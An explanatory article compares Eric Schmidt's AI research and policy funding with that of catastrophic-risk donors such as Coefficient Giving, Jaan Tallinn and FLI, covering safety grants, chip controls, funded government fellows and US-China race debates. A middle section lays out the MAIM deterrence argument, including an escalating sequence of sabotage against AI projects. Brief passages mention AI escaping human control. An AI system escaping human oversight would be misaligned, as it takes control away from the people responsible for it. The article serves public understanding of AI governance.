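The Schmidts very likely spend more on AI research than on SCSP if the safety grants, science fellowships and humanities award are counted together. The margin is uncertain because SCSP probably costs more now than in 2022, and Schmidt may pay for other policy work through Futures Action Network. The Schmidts spend less on the safety grants alone than on SCSP. The entire first round of those grants, which funds work at many institutions, cost less than one year of the think tank.

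AI research and AI policy are both small parts of the Schmidts' giving. A typical year's AI2050 awards plus the first safety round would equal about 8 percent of what the Schmidt Fund spent in 2024. SCSP accounted for about 8 percent of the Fund's spending in 2022. Schmidt Sciences' other recent commitments include $26 million to make climate models more useful for decisions and up to $20 million for eight researchers it calls "polymaths". It is also funding a space telescope and three ground-based observatories.

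### Do the research grants carry policy weight?

The research and policy programmes have the same founders and, at least until recently, shared a payroll. ProPublica's copy of the Schmidt Fund's 2024 return lists Mark Greaves, who runs Schmidt Sciences' AI centre, at $452,088, alongside two of SCSP's senior managers. When Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, it described the programme as the latest in a series of efforts to support AI research that included SCSP and a Yale programme on AI and "national power".

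SCSP has hired hardly anyone from Schmidt's other organisations, and sharing a funder does not mean that their staff work together. Schmidt Sciences asks for technical results in its calls for safety research proposals, and it does not select applicants for their positions on China, export controls or regulation.

The clearest link to government is in Britain, where Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project in July 2025. This research fund is led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Kolter and Bengio, both funded by Schmidt Sciences, joined the board that advises on the fund's strategy, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). The project has since announced its first 60 grants, and its total funding has reached £27 million, according to UK AISI.

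That does not make them Schmidt's representatives, because Schmidt Sciences is one of many backers and both men were prominent long before it funded them. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by some 30 governments and published in January 2025, shortly before Schmidt Sciences announced his grant. A funder that picks leading scientists will often have grantees who advise governments, whether or not its grants helped them into that role.

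The findings could matter more than the advisers. Schmidt Sciences wants tests strong enough to support a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If an agency adopted such a test, a Schmidt grant would have influenced which AI systems reach the public. A rule or official evaluation that cited a funded study would be good evidence of this. Schmidt Sciences gave no such example in its two 2025 announcements, but the programme was less than six months old at the time of the second.

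The grants also influence which questions researchers study, and the findings may not help Schmidt's policy agenda. SCSP wants Americans to adopt AI faster. If Schmidt-funded researchers found that current tests cannot show whether an advanced model is safe, that would strengthen the case for slowing down.

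## How does this agenda differ from that of catastrophic-risk funders?

The two kinds of donor disagree most about speed. Schmidt's policy groups want the United States to develop and adopt AI fast enough to stay ahead of China. Donors whose main concern is catastrophe are more willing to accept slower progress, and one of them campaigns for a halt. The two sides agree much more on chip exports and safety research, and they have sometimes funded the same organisations.

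### Three funders for comparison

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of the catastrophic-risk funders. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million, four times the size of the safety round Schmidt Sciences announced that month. Its policy grants include $55 million in 2019 to start CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in 2023. It also provided most of the early money for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

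Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. FLI campaigns as well as making grants. Its wealth comes mainly from cryptocurrency that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. In 2024 it offered up to $4 million for work on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

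These donors have also invested in AI. In May 2021 Tallinn led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which now makes some of the most capable AI models. Moskovitz and Schmidt also took part, while Schmidt was still chairing the national AI commission. Schmidt has been criticized for giving advice on an industry he had money in. A similar complaint could be made about Tallinn and Moskovitz, although neither held a comparable post in the American government.

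### Positions on eight points

FLI has stated the cautious position most bluntly. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. The letter also called for new regulators, audits, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm. In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports developing it.

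The best statements of Schmidt's position are the commission's 2021 report and the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The table compares the two agendas.

| Point | Schmidt and his policy groups | Catastrophic-risk funders |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared most | China gains a lasting technological and military lead | People misuse AI or lose control of it, with mass casualties |
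| Success | The United States and its allies lead in AI and use it widely | Advanced AI arrives without a disaster, or waits until it can |
| Research spending | $10 million for a first safety round in 2025, beside larger programmes in AI and science | About $40 million in one Coefficient Giving call in 2025, all for safety |
| Military use | Faster adoption, with only humans able to order nuclear strikes | FLI wants a treaty limiting autonomous weapons |
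| Regulation of developers | Selective and light | FLI wants audits, liability and a dedicated regulator |
| Pauses | Against | FLI in favour; Coefficient Giving's grantees disagree with one another |
| Export controls | In favour, at first mainly for chipmaking machines | CSET, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped make the case |
| Talks with China | In favour, at first mainly on weapons | In favour, with FLI wanting binding limits on AI itself |

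Schmidt Sciences does not fit the first column well. Its research agenda covers misaligned AI and ways of supervising systems more capable than people, and a Coefficient Giving grantee could run the same experiments. The contrast does hold for Schmidt's policy work, most clearly in the military row. SCSP publishes reports on how armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI, while FLI has campaigned since 2015 against weapons that choose their own targets.

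### Chip controls, for two different reasons

If CSET spread its $55 million over five years, it had $11 million a year, not far below the $13.4 million that SCSP cost in 2022. So Open Philanthropy had paid for a security think tank of roughly that size more than two years before Schmidt founded SCSP. Jason Matheny led CSET while serving on Schmidt's commission, and he was running RAND when Open Philanthropy made its 2023 grants there.

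The political scientist Henry Farrell traces American policy towards China partly to both donors. Farrell (2025), *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, describes a "New Washington Consensus" that rested on four beliefs: competition with China matters more than anything else, human-level AI is close, whoever builds it first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its control over chips. Farrell thinks Schmidt did more than anyone to shape this view. But he also cites a report in *Wired* by Graham Webster, who stressed CSET's role in linking arguments about human-level AI to research on vulnerabilities in China's chip supply. According to Webster's interviews, some Biden officials feared that China might be the first to build a system that could improve itself.

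The same export rule can serve both agendas. It can appeal to people worried about China because it weakens a rival. It can also appeal to people worried about catastrophe, because it limits how many developers can train the largest models, so fewer of them have to agree to be careful, and it gives the leader time to work on safety. Once there is a lead, the two groups disagree about how to use it, since the first wants to extend it and the second may want to use it to go slower.

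IT之家 reported that Schmidt has since told an SCSP expo that he and others in government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the controls had seemed effective but were starting to fail. He said Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips. His claim to a share of the credit for the controls seems at odds with the position of his own commission, which had warned in its report against sweeping controls on general-use chips.

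Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, also thinks the controls have failed. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he concluded from this that Washington and Beijing should negotiate on AI safety as the Cold War powers did on nuclear weapons. This position is closer to FLI's programme than to SCSP's, though Mallaby bases it on the failure of a policy that both strands had supported.

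### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks links the paper to catastrophic-risk funders, because his organisation had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The organisation is best known for a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark and Tallinn appear in the paper's acknowledgements.

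Hendrycks and colleagues call their main idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument runs as follows:

1. A country starts a project to build superintelligence, probably by having AI systems do AI research, each generation improving the next.
2. Its rivals see two likely endings. If the country keeps control, it could dominate them militarily. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone, including them.
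3. Both endings are bad enough that the rivals would rather wreck the project than wait. They could begin by spying and covertly damaging training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them.
4. The first country expects this, so it holds back or negotiates.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they like it, because data centres are easy to damage. They want governments to make the position more stable by telling each other how they would respond to particular projects, learning more about each other's projects and building big data centres away from cities.

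Deterrence is one of three parts. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting trained models from theft and building safeguards into them. The third is competitiveness, which includes Schmidt's older concerns: drones, military adoption of AI and a supply of chips that does not depend on Taiwan. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME, urges the United States to design and make more chips at home.

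The paper rejects the favourite proposals of both camps. It argues that a moratorium would be too hard to verify, since each government would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), written for readers worried about AI safety, says that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from competing for military advantage. The three men also opposed a "Manhattan Project", a crash government programme to build superintelligence first. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) explains that they thought such a programme could backfire. A congressional advisory commission on China had recommended one four months earlier, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an adviser to SCSP, had predicted one.

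Much of the criticism concerns whether MAIM would work. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that would be obvious. MAIM requires a state to act before a rival's AI project succeeds, so it has to know how far along that project is. A giant data centre is visible from orbit, but a better training method may be known to only a dozen people. Spying and the openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would both help, but neither would reveal every breakthrough in time.

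Another objection is that a country could protect its AI project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Defenders of MAIM can answer that fortifying a data centre takes years and that rivals would see the construction. This is a fair reply for buildings, but software defences can improve quickly and without rivals noticing.

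There is also a danger of war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on energy infrastructure among the attacks expected under this argument, and striking American or Chinese power stations would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. The reply is that governments would start with small, deniable sabotage and might never need to go further. That depends on the small attacks working, and better security would prevent them from working.

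*Against racing to AGI* does not treat MAIM as a form of racing, since deterrence would slow both countries down. Two years after opposing a voluntary pause, Schmidt was describing a world in which threats would produce something like a pause.

### Money from both sides

The companies behind the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay independent researchers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. It started with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, two philanthropic foundations, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The announcement named Schmidt rather than one of his organisations, and it did not say how much each donor gave. His share could have been a few million dollars or much less.

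All the donors later supported the same project. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, whom Schmidt Sciences had already funded, launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Its early backers included Tallinn, FLI, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences.

This joint funding is evidence that Schmidt takes the technical problem of controlling AI seriously, but it is weaker evidence that he agrees with catastrophic-risk funders about policy. A donor can fund research into unreliable models because such models might kill people or because an army can't use them, and the research may be the same either way.

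### Two ways to pay for government staff

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies, with money mainly from Open Philanthropy. Horizon's program was the closest equivalent to the FAS fellowships that Politico had investigated ten months earlier.

| | FAS fellows | Horizon fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | More than 20 donors, with Schmidt Futures giving under 30 percent | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
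| Who employs or pays the fellow | FAS, the agency, or both | Horizon |
| Legal route | IPA assignments and temporary federal appointments | Fellowship rules of the House and Senate; outside-staff schemes such as the IPA in agencies |
| Usual subject | Energy, programme evaluation and other fields | AI, biosecurity and other emerging technology |
| Disclosure | FAS listed fellows, but not who paid for each | Horizon named its fellows and main funders |
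| Main criticism | Schmidt's investments and access to officials | The funder's views on AI risk and its ties to AI companies |

Horizon's donor was easier to identify because Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money and published its grants. But this also made Horizon more dependent on a single donor than FAS was. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, Horizon would have had trouble paying its fellows, while FAS could have turned to its other funders.

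The ban on outside pay for federal officials covers only the executive branch, so Horizon's congressional fellows raised a different legal question from the FAS fellows in agencies. House and Senate rules have long allowed outside groups to pay for fellows. But Congress is arguably more sensitive, since a fellow there may help draft laws regulating AI developers.

The critics quoted by Politico worried that Horizon's fellows would draw lawmakers towards speculative disasters and away from harms such as discrimination. They also feared a licensing system that would protect leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy or its donors had ties. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their views on AI risk and that its funders did not choose the placements. FAS offered much the same defence, and it has the same weakness, since a donor can influence which subjects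 get experts without picking anyone. In the FAS case, however, an email connected a donor to a named person before the job began, and Politico reported no such email for Horizon.

### Is losing the race the greater danger?

Supporters of racing China on AI argue that safety depends on which country leads. They say that if China led, an authoritarian government would decide how the most powerful systems behave, and American safety standards would have little influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took an extreme version of this view in September 2026, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, named more specific dangers, including stronger Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks on American industry.

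Some people who fear losing control of AI also hold this view. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might escape human control and argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he sees a contradiction in Amodei's position, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant, there is little reason to assume the American government would still control it.

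The opposing argument is that a race leaves developers too little time to be careful. Under FLI's 2017 Asilomar principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. *Against racing to AGI* argues at greater length that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and gives safety researchers less chance to finish their work. It also casts doubt on the claim that the winner would gain complete power over the loser, the prize supposed to justify the risk.

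Competition with China may also drive American AI companies less than they suggest. In Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg columnist writes that the companies often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another. If she is right, a deal with Beijing would not be enough to slow them. In Hyams (2026), *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, the businessman Chris Hyams blames a belief in acceleration for its own sake. He sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI guardrails, so he has a side in the argument.

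The size of the American lead affects how much a pause would cost. If the United States is *L* months ahead and alone stops for *P* months, while China continues at the same speed, the remaining lead is

*L* − *P*.

A six-month pause would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months and eliminate a six-month lead. The actual loss may be smaller, because China's progress depends partly on America's. Elgan lists ways that American advances reach China, including open models, theft and "distillation", in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. A halt in the United States would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. By the same reasoning, faster progress by American companies also speeds up China's.

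Many writers in 2026 look for a position between racing and stopping. Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department when it imposed the 2022 chip controls. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she argues that the United States should outcompete China on technology and work with it on the risks. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Gewirtz and Sheehan think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two countries still have plenty to discuss.

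The main obstacle is verification, the same problem that led Hendrycks and colleagues to reject a moratorium. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes an agreement that does not need trust, with shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce. Thorbecke sets a lower bar and would count talks as successful if each government learned what the other feared and how it was responding, so that suspicion did not lead either to speed up.

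Earlier dialogues give little ground for optimism. Singer (2026) acknowledges in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that they failed, though he thought a new one could do better. By September 2026 the two governments had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt, and a social media account linked to Chinese state television had warned that such talks could become another way to contain China. American export controls, which both funding strands supported, make that suspicion easier to understand and may therefore have made an agreement harder to reach.

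The idea of slowing down has nonetheless become more mainstream. In the same month, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments related to a proposed slowdown, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In 2023, a pause was much easier to treat as a demand from outside the industry.

### Schmidt's changing views

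Schmidt's early position was that America should keep advancing AI. In March 2021, as the commission published its final report, he appeared on the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021) to discuss how America could win the technology contest. In a book he published that year with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, he wrote that if the United States and its allies halted progress on AI, "the result would not be a more peaceful world".

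He gave the same reason for opposing FLI's pause letter. In April 2023 he said a six-month pause "will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023), though he wanted people to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. He was also concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2024 interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he said that when AI agents start communicating in ways people can't understand, it may be time to unplug them. But it is hard to see how one country could do that if its rival would not, and his answer on the pause did not resolve that problem.

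His estimates of the gap between the two countries have changed several times.

| Date of statement | How far behind Schmidt put China |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Had believed two to two and a half years; now "very close behind" |
| June 2025 | About six months, in a hypothetical scenario |
| June 2025 or May 2026 | Less than six months, down from one to two years a year earlier |
| Around July 2026 | Half a year |
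| October 2026 | About six months, down from one to two years "a year or two ago" |

The first entry comes from CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, in which Schmidt admitted he had been wrong. The third entry's date is uncertain because IT之家 placed the talk in May 2026 but called the event SCSP's second expo, which was in June 2025.

These figures do not show a steadily shrinking lead. Schmidt said in late 2024 that Chinese models had caught up or nearly caught up, but in October 2026 he described a gap of one to two years at around that time. He may have been comparing different things, such as the best published models and overall capability. Bauschard's question about what it means to "lead in AI" applies here, because a country can have the best models but be behind in cost or in how many people use them.

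The estimates also affect his argument against the pause. If he thought in 2023 that China was at least two years behind, a six-month halt would still have left the United States about 18 months ahead. His objection is stronger now that the gap is only six months. But the small gap also weakens the case for racing, since a six-month lead is unlikely to give lasting control over how the world uses AI.

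In early 2025 Schmidt still had high expectations for the race to build AGI. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Farrell, he predicted that systems as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by 2030. At SCSP's expo that June, Goldman reported, he described a rival six months behind the United States to show how the race could become destabilising. The scenario follows the same reasoning as MAIM. If AI can improve itself, a country that is slightly behind may believe it will never catch up and be tempted to sabotage the leader.

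By August 2025 Schmidt had changed his emphasis. He and Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it might let China get ahead in using existing technology. Farrell reads this as Schmidt abandoning the bet on AGI that had justified the chip controls. That may be too strong, because *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025), written that December, still said that AGI could shift the global balance of power. It described several overlapping contests, with China pursuing wide adoption while American companies pursued AGI.

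But the change creates a problem for MAIM, which assumes that each side fears the other's drive for superintelligence. If China cares much less about superintelligence than the United States does, as Schmidt and Xu argued, American projects are the more likely targets of sabotage, and a paper meant to steady the rivalry mainly explains why China might attack American data centres.

His tone towards China has softened as well. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he called for the two countries to work together. At a business summit in San Francisco on October 22, 2026, he said that their competition in AI was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also predicted that most countries would eventually use Chinese models, which were cheaper and faster to deploy.

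China Daily's report warrants some caution because the paper belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in an American billionaire saying that China is no enemy. The item is also short and paraphrases him, so it may omit qualifications he made. The remarks are still believable because they resemble what he had said in Shanghai, and he could have made them without giving up on competition. At the SCSP expo, he said that he liked America having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open-source AI, which was largely outside the control of America or anyone else.

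Schmidt's business interests are also relevant to what he says about the AI race with China. In a discussion with the economist Alan Blinder, reported in ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* in July 2026, Schmidt said he now had a data-centre business. He put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at about $50 billion and said American technology companies would need another 90 to 100 gigawatts by 2030. A policy of building quickly to stay ahead of China would suit that business better than a long pause would.

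### Critics of both strands

Other critics think both groups of donors are worried about the wrong things. Winters, of the privacy group EPIC, judges AI policy by whether it protects civil rights, and thought Schmidt's agenda failed that test by putting development ahead of limits on harmful uses. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, told Politico in 2022 that investment in the government's AI capacity had grown dramatically, with "not much in limiting its harmful use".

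Researchers made a similar complaint about FLI a few months later. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied to the pause letter that AI was already causing harm. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, they argued, and power was concentrating in a few firms. In their view, talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from the businesses responsible. Horizon's critics made the same argument about congressional staff.

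The complaint is stronger against Schmidt's policy groups than against FLI. In its letter, FLI asked for audits, liability and ways to label AI-generated material, all of which could help people harmed by AI today. The commission proposed audits and risk assessments only for the government's own systems. Coefficient Giving is harder to place, because the research it funds on supervising advanced AI may eventually make ordinary products more reliable but offers little to someone just denied a loan by a faulty system.
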